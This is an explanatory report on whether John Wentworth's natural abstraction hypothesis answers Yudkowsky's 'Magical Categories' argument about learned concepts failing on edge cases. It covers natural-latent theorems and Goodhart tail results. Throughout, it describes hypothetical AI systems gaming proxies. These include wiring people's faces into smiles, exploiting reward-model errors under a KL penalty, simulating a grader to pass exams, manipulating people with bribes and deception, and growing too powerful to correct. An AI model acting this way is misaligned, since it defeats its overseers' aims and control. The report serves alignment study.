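# Natural abstractions as a reply to Yudkowsky's "Magical Categories"

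## Yudkowsky's edge-case argument and the hypothesis set against it

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a wide range of minds, human and artificial, converge on roughly the same abstractions because the structure of the world determines them. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that keeps the information useful for predicting distant things and drops the rest. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), has developed the idea since about 2020.

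In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticized a simple method for giving a machine good values: people label examples of something they want, the machine learns a concept from the labels, and engineers make that concept its goal. Yudkowsky argued that the machine will learn some concept that fits every label but still goes wrong on edge cases, which are cases unlike the training examples. Concepts that fit the training examples equally well can give different results on such cases. A weak machine seldom meets them, but a very strong one may seek them out through extreme optimization, a search over outcomes so wide that it finds the highest-scoring ones, however unusual. If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the machine's concepts may be close to ours to begin with. How much that helps depends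 on whether they still match ours on the unusual outcomes such a search finds.

### Hibbard's happiness recognizer

Yudkowsky's example came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected controlling robots by laws because laws are always ambiguous, and he pictured a super-intelligent lawyer hunting for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce the behavior that caused it. Hibbard warned against reducing these values to one number, such as average happiness, because a machine could raise it by causing the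 deaths of unhappy people.

In this design, the recognizer is built first, from a simple machine, and stays fixed while the rest of the system develops around it. The system may later learn a great deal about people, but none of that changes its values.

Yudkowsky had been making his objection for years. Hibbard's mailing-list reply of May 2003 contains an early version, in which "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" satisfy the recognizer. By 2006 Yudkowsky had changed the example to molecule-sized smiley faces covering the galaxy.

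The 2008 essay makes the point with a parable. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. The network correctly sorts 100 more photos that the researchers had held back, but it does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photos. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky says the story might not be true, and commenters who traced the citations found many versions, no firm source and signs of an urban legend. Even if the story is false, success on test photos does not guarantee success on photos from a different source.

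A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. If a concept is any way of sorting all those images into positive and negative, there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled image eliminates half of the remaining concepts, but however many images have been labelled, exactly half of the concepts that remain include any given unlabelled image. Labels alone therefore carry no information about new images, and a learner with no preference among concepts would need a label for every one of the 2^65,536 images. A real learner generalizes from old cases to new ones through its inductive bias, the tendency to prefer some concepts over others that fit the data equally well.

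The count shows that learners' success depends on the bias, not that learners fail, and it doesn't measure how good real biases are. Yudkowsky was probably too pessimistic about them. He ridiculed the idea of making a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing games, and sixteen years later a commenter pointed out that ChessGPT does more or less this.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI with a small training set in which three smiles are labelled positive and some frowns, some cats, a boat and a car are labelled negative. The AI grows into a superintelligence and encounters new things, including a fourth smile, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. One concept that fits the training set adds only the fourth smile to the positives. Another adds the molecular smiley faces as well. The data don't favour either concept, so which one the AI adopts depends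 on how it performs induction. The correct concept is the one its makers want.

That last step is central to the essay. Hibbard immediately sees that a molecular smiley face is not a smile, but Yudkowsky thinks this is because Hibbard knows what he wants his AI to do. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. Yudkowsky considers "smile", as Hibbard uses it, an unnatural category because its boundary depends sensitively on complicated human values, which people mostly don't notice when they label ordinary photographs.

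Yudkowsky's other example, the case of Terri Schiavo, is harder. Schiavo was an American woman whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight after she suffered severe brain damage. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that learned "living" and "dead" from pictures of people in ancient Greece could not work out whether switching off her life support was murder. His reason is that nobody in ancient Greece kept breathing with half their brain gone, so the considerations that matter in her case never influenced the labels. The essay passes quickly over a difference between this example and the smiley face. People have a ready answer about the smiley face that the data did not convey, but they had to argue their way to an answer about Schiavo, and it is not obvious that there was a finished human concept for any machine to converge on.

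### Telling things apart and classifying them

Hibbard's best-known reply predates "Magical Categories", which quotes it and argues against it in detail. In June 2006, responding to a draft book chapter by Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2006) wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than people, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it needs an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

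Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that classifying two things takes more than telling them apart. Any two different photographs are different strings of ones and zeros, and a trivial program can detect that. Classifying them means deciding which category each belongs to. He illustrated this by reversing the tank story. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector and got a tank detector, they would have thought the network just as stupid. A network the size of a planet, given the same photos, would have failed in the same way.

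This answers the charge of contradiction, but Hibbard had a better argument. His answer of 15 June 2006 started from the fact that people agree very widely in how they classify things, or they could not understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as they do if agreement with them reinforces its classifications. He also replaced the hard-wired recognizer with one that keeps learning. His argument now depends on the machine's training signal rather than its intelligence, as it should, and the human consensus on the smiley face is clear enough.

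The remaining problem is that human agreement has become a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Yudkowsky considers this revised version in his essay and predicts that the AI would mass-produce whatever fits its concept of a programmer saying yes.

### Boundary, maximization, motivation

The problem so far has been that the learned concept classifies edge cases differently from how its makers would, which this report calls the boundary problem. Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard a recognizer without this fault, one that covers every human facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and no others. In his scenario, the AI behaves well while it is weak because it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies.

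The wired face is a smile by Hibbard's own standard, so the AI hasn't misclassified an edge case, but the result is still horrific. This is the maximization problem, in which the most extreme instance of a concept is unwanted even if the concept's boundary is right. Hibbard's later thinking suggests that a better concept wouldn't solve it, though one could argue that he wanted happiness and not smiles. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) gave up even an improved version of the plan, in which the AI values people's long-term life satisfaction, because he now accepted that the AI would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He declared the smiley-face argument moot because he had found what he considered the real mistake.

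In the motivation problem, by contrast, the AI has the right concept but does not pursue what it describes. A superintelligence might understand human happiness better than any psychologist and use that knowledge only to predict people while pursuing some other goal.

Readers have argued for years about which of these the essay was about. Rob Bensinger, later a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, argued for motivation in the comments under the essay. He wrote that the worry is that a superintelligence will be indifferent to morality, not that it will misunderstand it. He added that its makers cannot wait for it to become wise and then ask it for better values, because by then it may be too powerful to correct. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) accepts that MIRI never expected AIs to lack an understanding of human values. He says its writers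 did expect it to be hard to obtain a function that gives the value of any outcome and that engineers could in principle hand to a maximizer. Barnett lists two separate difficulties they saw in this, that human value is complex and that a maximizer will find bizarre edge cases.

Most of "Magical Categories" reads as an argument about category boundaries. Yudkowsky says the real problem is a communication problem, that of "transmitting category boundaries" that no training data can fully delineate. But Hibbard's design ties the boundary to motivation. If the early recognizer becomes the machine's values, any error in the recognizer is an error in what the machine pursues. The machine may later form a correct concept for its own predictions, but this doesn't correct its values. It can then know what we mean and still pursue the wrong thing.

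The dispute resumed in 2024, when Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, presented the molecular smiley face to a language model, which did not accept it as a smile. Turner took this as evidence that Yudkowsky's "magical categories" work. Another commenter, Paul Crowley, objected that a model trained to please human raters would give that answer in any case. The test counts against the strongest form of the boundary claim, though the example had been online for sixteen years and the model may have seen it in training. The test also doesn't show what a system would build if it searched for whatever scores highest under its concept of a smile.

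### Legg's deep abstractions

The reply closest to Wentworth's came within days of the essay, from a commenter who signed as Shane. He was Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind; another commenter uses his full name, and he refers to the universal intelligence measure as his own. Legg agreed that maximizing happy faces is a bad goal. But he held that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence would not mistake smiley faces for happy people and pursue them. In his view, the tank network failed because it started from nothing and saw a few biased photos. A machine with wide experience would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, and engineers could then open up its "brain" and connect its goals to them. A later reader recognized the natural abstraction hypothesis in Legg's argument.

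Yudkowsky answered that no single deep abstraction classifies a given thing. An apple, for example, is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic good. Legg insisted that some categories do exist in the world, because they help an agent predict and act across many goals. Yudkowsky conceded that some structure is useful for prediction whatever one's aims, but he claimed that the categories people need for decisions can group things differently.

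Yudkowsky uses poisons as an example. No natural grouping of substances by their own properties picks out the poisonous ones, because whether a substance is poisonous depends on how it interacts with the human body. Legg replied that he knew hemlock was poisonous from the story of Socrates, without ever having seen any, and that a superintelligence could learn it the same way. Yudkowsky had already allowed that experiments can find this boundary, so the example gives his argument little support. His example of a motorcyclist without a helmet is stronger. The thought "he needs a helmet" does not improve a prediction of what the rider will do or what will happen to him, and it is natural only for someone who cares whether he lives.

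Legg then pointed out that much of ordinary life consists of moral talk, from soap operas to politics to a friend's break-up. He argued that a machine must understand people's ethics to predict them. Yudkowsky answered that it only has to understand what people believe about ethics. Predicting religious fundamentalists requires a model of their beliefs about God, not a theory of what God is like. If Bob thinks there is a diamond in a safe he cannot open, his belief predicts his behaviour whether or not the diamond is there. An AI that manipulates people would learn what wins their approval, including bribes and deception, but it would have no reason to work out what they would approve of if they knew the facts and had long enough to reflect.

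By this stage the disagreement had narrowed. Legg claimed only that current human morality is a natural category for a machine surrounded by humans, and he said the machine need not adopt it as a goal. Yudkowsky was asking for an idealized morality that nobody yet has in their head, though he conceded that the step to it from a good predictive model of people might be short enough for programmers to take. A convergence of concepts could supply the predictive model, but it is much less clear whether it would also supply the idealized morality. Legg offered only an intuition that a superintelligence would think about it.

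### Wentworth's tree

Wentworth proposed a mechanism that would produce the good abstractions Legg had asserted exist. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) begins with a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest. The simulation contains everything there is to know about trees, but nothing in it marks which molecules make up a tree. Neural networks that learn to predict data, by contrast, often have a simple internal counterpart of "tree", such as one neuron or one direction in activation space. This happens across many architectures and datasets, which raises the question of why such different systems would all learn the concept of a tree.

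Wentworth's explanation is noise. The exact position of each molecule in a tree does have effects on distant things, but the jostling of air molecules in between wipes out the signal. A butterfly's wings may alter the course of a hurricane, yet someone who does not know what all the other butterflies are doing cannot use that fact to predict anything. What survives the distance is a small summary, and a concept is natural if it captures everything that survives and does not depend much on what exactly one means by "far away". Any system with limited capacity does well to store the summary and forget the molecules. (Wentworth and David Lorell later turned this into a formal object, the natural latent.)

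Wentworth extends the idea to values more cautiously. Human values are a jumble of evolved heuristics, but a tree is a biological jumble too, and "tree" is still a good summary. He argues that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way, and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns, so values are part of the information in the summary. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a branching pattern is easy to see, whereas the judgements that rule out a molecular smiley face may never show in anyone's behaviour until the case comes up. Wentworth gave the whole path from such concepts to an aligned AI only about a 10% chance.

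He was not writing a rebuttal of "Magical Categories". He names three other Yudkowsky essays as background, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", "Value is Fragile" and "Thou Art Godshatter", and none of the posts that the forum lists as linking to "Magical Categories" is recognizably his. But the hypothesis directly addresses Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts. The count is a problem only if a learner could settle on any of the 2^(2^65,536) possibilities. If noise and limited capacity push every learner towards the same short list, the other possibilities hardly matter. If that list had a million concepts, twenty labels would be enough to single out one, provided that each label halved the number of remaining candidates.

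Yudkowsky's apple example applies to this proviso. Labels can separate two candidates only if some training example falls under one and not the other, and even a short list may well include several natural concepts that agree on every photograph taken. For example, "a person who is smiling" and "a thing shaped like a smile" both look like good summaries, and both capture information that is still available from across a room.

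## What theorems say about shared concepts and extreme optimization

Wentworth's short list of natural concepts helps only if people and machines draw on the same list. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a theorem about when they must. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables, a possibility made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's hidden variable contains hers, whatever Bob's model looks like.

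### Mediation and redundancy

The observations come in at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the states of two separate regions of a gas. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

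The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Any one region gives a very good estimate of it, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing more about those in a distant one. Mediation requires Λ to contain everything the two parts share, and redundancy excludes everything else. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a complete copy of X₁ satisfies mediation and a constant satisfies redundancy.

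By the theorem, if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's variable satisfies mediation, then Alice's variable is a function of Bob's. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob's variable is fixed, so Alice's variable as computed from X₁ is independent of Alice's variable as computed from X₂. But redundancy makes these the same quantity, and a quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so fixing Bob's variable also fixes Alice's.

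Alice has no other way to get this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable. Her variable must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition. The guarantee makes Alice's variable a function of Bob's, but Bob's may contain much that hers lacks. If both are natural latents, each is a function of the other.

The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits. The redundancy error ε_red limits the average uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing only one part of the data. The mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Bob's variable is fixed. Bob's variable leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records the median, and then does the same again. The two medians nearly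 always match unless the bias is close to one half. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits and the mediation error is zero, so the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median.

The theorem assumes that the agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, that they agree on how to divide the observations into those parts, and that Bob's variable accounts for everything the parts have in common. It doesn't show that a natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if the parts obey some deterministic constraint and are otherwise independent, and Wentworth and Lorell say that many distributions have none, even approximately. They don't discuss human values. For a value concept, redundancy looks like the hard condition to meet, because several separate parts of the world would each have to reveal where the concept's boundary lies.

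### Older objections and condensation

The 2025 theorem repairs some faults in Wentworth's earlier mathematics. In 2023, three researchers wrote full proofs of two earlier results and listed what they thought was missing. One of those results, the telephone theorem, describes what information survives along an endless chain of variables, each influencing the next. The researchers objected that everyday concepts apply at finite distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy. They also found that several central claims had only rough proof sketches. Wentworth accepted most of this. The new theorem addresses these objections because it needs only two variables, has a complete proof and comes with an error bound.

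Their objection about the choice of variables still stands. They imagined two particles that are always both to the left or both to the right of some point. If the variables are the two positions, either one reveals the side, so the system contains redundant information. If the variables are the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physical locality gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. One critic remained sceptical because physicists routinely use centres of mass. Wentworth and Lorell now explicitly list agreement on the division as an assumption.

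The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, and computing it may be infeasible. The critics gave the example of a one-way function, which is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. A message scrambled this way still contains all the original information, but nobody can practically recover it. Wentworth agreed that the theory had to deal with how minds encode their concepts. Engineers looking for "happiness" inside a network would need a translation they can actually compute.

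The theorem also doesn't settle where one concept stops and the next begins. Any patch of a gear reveals both the gear's speed and its temperature, so it also reveals mixtures of them, such as speed multiplied by temperature. The theorem treats the pair "speed and temperature" as equivalent to the pair "speed times temperature and speed divided by temperature", because both contain the same information. But a machine with one of the mixtures as its goal would behave quite differently from one with speed as its goal.

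Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is an attempt to describe how information divides into concepts. Abram Demski's essay *Condensation* explains it with the analogy of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it bears on. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook that has any of those tags, and the less text fetched in total, the better. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so differential equations should get their own notebook. Otherwise, a clerk answering questions on both subjects would fetch the same material twice.

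In the mathematical version, hidden variables replace notebooks and entropy replaces the amount of text. The total entropy used to answer a set of questions cannot fall below the joint entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every possible set. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains Eisenstat's proof that any two perfect condensations match piece by piece. Each variable in one, taken together with the more widely shared variables above it, is a function of the corresponding group in the other. A weaker version covers imperfect condensations, and the agreement between two natural latents follows as a special case. This is progress on dividing up information, but it doesn't separate the gear's speed from its temperature, because condensation merges variables that contribute to exactly the same observations, and speed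 and temperature both contribute to every patch.

### One disagreement in a million

All these error bounds are averages, and an invented example (not Wentworth and Lorell's) shows why that matters. Two data streams share one bit, a fair coin flip, and each has private noise. The shared bit is an exact natural latent because either stream reveals it and the streams have nothing else in common. Now suppose that the second stream's copy of the bit is wrong in one case in a million, and that people's concept follows the bit in stream one while an AI's concept follows the bit in stream two.

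The two concepts are almost identical by the theorem's measure. Someone who knows the value of one has, on average, about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the other, which is below the theorem's bound of about 0.00004.

Suppose the AI looks for outcomes in which its bit is 1. If it picked one at random, it would hit a disagreement only once in a million tries. Disagreements become a problem if the AI favors them for some other reason, such as that they are easier to produce, as a molecular smiley face is easier to produce than a happy person. Ten million random outcomes will include about ten disagreements, and in about five of those the AI's bit is 1 and the people's bit is 0. If those five are the easiest to produce, a search for the easiest outcome returns one of them. A planner that can set the streams itself can produce a disagreement every time.

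The theorem does not cover this, because its errors are averages over the agents' original distribution, which the optimizer has replaced. Applying the theorem afresh to the new world doesn't help, because it guarantees some translation in each world, but the translation may differ between worlds. In the new world, the AI's bit is always 1 and the people's bit is always 0, so either bit determines the other without error, but the translation now turns the AI's "yes" into our "no".

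Statisticians also treat these as two separate problems. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between inferring hidden structure from observed variation and inferring what that structure implies under unobserved conditions, and they argue that reliable generalization requires understanding both. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, defines an abstraction's quality by its average error over a set of questions. A frictionless plane is a good abstraction for someone whose questions hardly depend on friction. Extreme optimization changes which questions matter, and a question that carried almost no weight in the average can become the only important one. Condensation has the same weakness. It requires efficient answers to every set of questions, however rarely anyone asks them, but it measures efficiency by entropy, which is an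 average over states of the world.

### Agents that predict their own interventions

A defender of natural abstractions could reply that a capable planner has to predict the results of its actions, including unusual ones. An AI that can set the two streams separately can't model them as one bit if it is to predict what happens when they differ.

A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt supports part of this reply. Lionel Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (2026), illustrates it with an agent choosing between two medical treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment works, and an experimenter sets this variable to 1 with a probability that changes gradually. The experimenter can infer how effective the agent takes each treatment to be from the probability at which it switches between them. By repeating this, the experimenter can recover a causal model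 of everything that affects the agent's score. The model is nearly correct if the agent does nearly as well as possible under every intervention in a large family, and exact if the agent is perfect.

Levine points out that the result holds only if the experimenter already knows what the agent is trying to achieve and the agent's decision cannot change the parts of the environment that feed into its score. A follow-up by Richens, Everitt and David Abel covers agents with multi-step goals and recovers the agents' predictions of what their actions will do. Neither theorem shows how, or whether, the agent represents its model internally.

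Levine does not apply these results to edge cases, but they suggest that a very capable agent would model both bits correctly and know exactly where they disagree. Its goal could still depend on either bit, because the training data hardly distinguish them. With 100,000 labelled cases drawn at random, there is only about a 10% chance that even one shows a disagreement. The people training the agent may not see both bits either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a drone whose camera and laser readings go to both an AI and a human. The AI may guess the shape and distance of the objects in view much better than the human can. But developers cannot make a training objective depend directly on something they can't observe, so they can reward only what shows up in the readings.

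### Selecting hard for an imperfect score

The two streams are an extreme case of a score that is almost always right. Other scores are slightly wrong everywhere, and whether selecting hard for high scores gives good results then depends on how often large errors occur.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as U = V + X, where V is an outcome's true value and X is the error. They study the expected true value of outcomes whose score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and large errors are rare enough (a light tail), the expected true value also grows without limit, provided that the true value has no upper bound. If the error has a heavy tail, one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value falls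 back to what it would be with no selection.

Suppose the true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is independent of it with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the error is also normal, the expected true value is always four fifths of the score. The last column uses a heavy-tailed error with the same standard deviation (a rescaled Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom).

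| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.04 |

At a score of 3, the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. At higher scores, the values in the heavy-tailed column drop sharply, because a high score is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge true value.

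Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on language models trained to score highly on a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings. Engineers usually penalize the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, measuring the drift by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, this penalty may not help. The language model can behave normally almost all the time and, with a small probability of about c/t, produce outputs that score above an enormous threshold t. This adds roughly c to its average score however large t is, while the measured drift shrinks towards zero as t grows. The average score can therefore be made arbitrarily high with no gain in true value. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled seemed to have light tails.

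Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value, as it probably does in practice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only mediocre outcomes, those with a true value between −1 and 1, have normally distributed error, and the rest have none. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outcomes with large positive errors. As selection gets harder, the expected true value approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range, rather than 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, but they are still right that harder selection stops bringing improvement. Capping the score prevents the heavy-tailed disaster but can cause other problems. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

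A small average difference between an AI's concept and ours is therefore only weakly reassuring. The differences that matter are in rare cases, especially those that the AI's concept scores highest, and neither natural latents nor condensation limits how large those differences can be.

### Whether a slightly wrong goal must end badly

These results also count against the opposite inference, that a slightly wrong goal makes the outcome worthless. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. In his example, a future that had lost only our dislike of boredom might consist of one perfect experience replayed forever. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument for this fragility. The best he finds is that a slightly wrong goal may track the right one over familiar outcomes but lose all connection with it over the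 much larger space that extreme optimization searches. He denies that this is an "airtight argument" that a goal has to be exactly right, because someone still has to explain when and why the connection breaks. The normal-error column in the table supports Carlsmith, since harder selection on that score keeps producing more true value even though the score is wrong almost everywhere.

Carlsmith tests the argument on people. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about many ordinary cases. He suggests that with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. But if every small difference in values had such results, hardly anyone could trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after reading a book that changed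 them a little. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than a machine that fills the universe with paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values don't lead to disaster even under extreme optimization, and learning which ones don't would provide useful evidence about AI. He also traces much of the danger to the assumption that a single agent gains control of everything and optimizes without restraint. If other agents can still check it, a flaw in its goal does less damage.

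## The exchange between Wentworth, Yudkowsky and their critics

None of these theorems proves that human values are among the concepts people and machines share. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict data, including neural networks, would form a simple internal representation of human values. Given such a representation, he saw a 10 to 20% chance that further training on human feedback would produce an AI that acts on it. The product is 7 to 14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He roughly halved that estimate for the long term, when AIs would be designing their successors.

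The feedback step depends on the human ratings being noisy. Ratings are only a proxy for people's values, and a network that models them perfectly has learned what raters reward. But if the ratings fit people's real values about as well as they fit the raters' habits, a network that already represents the values can score well by reusing that representation, which is easier than learning the raters' habits from scratch. Wentworth calls the reused representation "a proxy for our proxy". The ratings have to be accurate enough to point to the values but too noisy for the network to learn how people produced them, and he admits that there may be no such middle range. He expected failures to come mainly from engineers keeping the systems that seem to work, whether or not they do.

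A commenter under the essay raised another difficulty. A network that predicts people well would represent both their values and what various groups say about values. Ratings based on what people say would fit one of the latter concepts better than the values themselves, and less noisy ratings would fit it even more closely.

### Values and the things people value

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepted part of the argument in his review of *Alignment By Default*, agreeing that brains and image-recognition networks both have a concept of a tree and that neither has a concept of "head or thumb but not any other body part". He credited this partly to the learners, which share a bias towards patterns that recur and stay in one place. He thought "human values" was a much worse candidate for a natural abstraction. If the term means what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very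 long reflection, Byrnes could look at ten examples and not recognize what they were examples of. If it means whatever people call values, an AI can learn it from text without any help from natural abstractions, but he considered that concept a contradictory mess. He would not want to live with an AI that maximized "human values" in the sense used in the average YouTube video.

Wentworth replied that he was confident only that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. These inputs are the everyday things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, rather than quantum fields. He was much less confident about the values themselves, for the reasons Byrnes gave. In another comment, he added that values vary between cultures far more than the concept of a tree does. He said that practically everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed the distinction between values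 and their inputs. Their mistake was partly understandable, because the 70% estimate was for a representation of values.

The two claims are compatible if human values have a short description for a system that already has the natural concepts. Wentworth told another reviewer that this was all he needed. How short the description is remains an open question. If, to use an invented figure, it took 10,000 bits even in terms of people, trees and pain, engineers would need at least 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and these would have to cover the cases on which the candidate descriptions differ.

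Wentworth is not confident that human values are natural abstractions, which concedes much of what Yudkowsky argued in 2008. Yudkowsky's claim was about categories whose boundaries depend on human values, and it is compatible with a machine having the concept of a person. The part Wentworth does defend still helps with Yudkowsky's original example. If "person" is a shared concept and the AI's goal concerns people, molecular smiley faces would not satisfy the goal, because they aren't people. But people with their faces wired into smiles still would, and ruling out that outcome requires human values themselves.

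### Saplings, logs and plastic Christmas trees

Even "tree" has edge cases. One commenter on the 2020 essay predicted that the "tree" neurons in two networks trained on different data would often respond differently to things only roughly like a tree. Whether logs, saplings, petrified trees and plastic Christmas trees counted would depend on the training data, the architecture and possibly the random seed.

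A statistical comparison in the same discussion explains why. With enough data, statisticians who separate a mixture of bell curves will all recover the same original curves. But they can split an L-shaped patch of evenly scattered points into two rectangles in two ways, with the corner belonging to either the upright or the foot, and more data won't show which split is right. Whether learners must agree therefore depends on how the data are distributed, which fits Wentworth and Lorell's later finding that many distributions have no natural latent.

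In ordinary training data, human values may correlate with dopamine levels, the curve of people's lips and presses of a reward button. A network's "values" neuron could be tracking values or any of these correlates, and a commenter expected that optimizing it enough would produce "the equivalent of a universe tiled with tiny smiley faces".

Wentworth has answered a similar challenge elsewhere. A critic asked whether an acorn, a sprouted seed in a plastic bag or a log stripped of its bark is a tree, and Wentworth replied that these were the wrong questions. A cluster of data with a mean of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08 has a precise definition, even though some points at its edge are hard to classify. He thinks that "tree" and "human values" likewise refer to real patterns in the world. An AI directed at such a pattern can keep learning about it without having to classify every borderline case.

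That explains how people can share a word and still disagree about its boundaries. An optimizer, however, has to rank outcomes, including those on the fringe. Suppose a second learner puts the variance of Wentworth's cluster at 2.20. At the centre, the two learners' probability densities differ by less than 3%, but 20 units away they differ by a factor of about 180. How much this matters depends on the goal. An AI that wants a typical tree will look near the centre of the cluster, where the learners agree, but one that wants as many trees as possible from a fixed stock of material will look for the object that uses the least material and still counts as a tree, which is likely to be on the fringe.

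Byrnes listed this among the unsolved problems. Engineers would have to choose the right concepts, point the AI at them, and detect when conditions are so unfamiliar that a concept breaks down. He thought Wentworth's 10% estimate was much too high, though he wanted designers to build an AI's motivation around abstract concepts such as human flourishing.

### Wentworth's guess about Yudkowsky

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) looked for a single belief that would turn his picture of AI into Yudkowsky's if he changed it. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. He quoted Yudkowsky's 2022 list of dangers, which describes an AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

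If the hypothesis fails, Wentworth considers a 99% chance of doom reasonable. Human concepts would have no faithful translation into the AI's ontology, or the translation would be so long that engineers would need extreme precision to install it. The AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words mean to us. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would care about its own version of "human" and might replace us with something that fits that version and takes fewer resources. Researchers who inspected its internals would find only loose correlations with human concepts. Wentworth gave a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right about this. One commenter doubted that the replacements would be worthless, since an uploaded mind is also very different from a biological human and may still be human in the ways that matter.

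Other readers asked how an AI could talk to people without using their concepts. Wentworth gave the example of an AI that models the world as quantum fields. It can pass an exam without thinking about what the questions mean, by simulating the grader as a physical system and finding the answers that get the best marks. Another commenter described how such an AI could fail after training. If engineers trained it to reproduce a philosopher's judgements, it might learn to predict the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room. Once the philosopher left, it would go on predicting those waves, which would no longer have anything to do with moral philosophy.

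Wentworth was playing devil's advocate here. He expects real systems to use abstractions because an AI would need an enormous amount of computing power to simulate everything at this level. But the example does show that an AI can predict people's answers perfectly during training and still have the wrong concept.

### Reflective concepts

Yudkowsky replied within about a day, and his view was milder than Wentworth had guessed. He expected noticeable overlap between human and AI concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap for concepts about actions and what they make possible, and the least for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the internals of the mind that holds them. For example, whether something is "easy to understand" depends on the mind trying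 to understand it, and an AI that has nothing like human effort might instead sort problems by which kinds of method work on them. He considered both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

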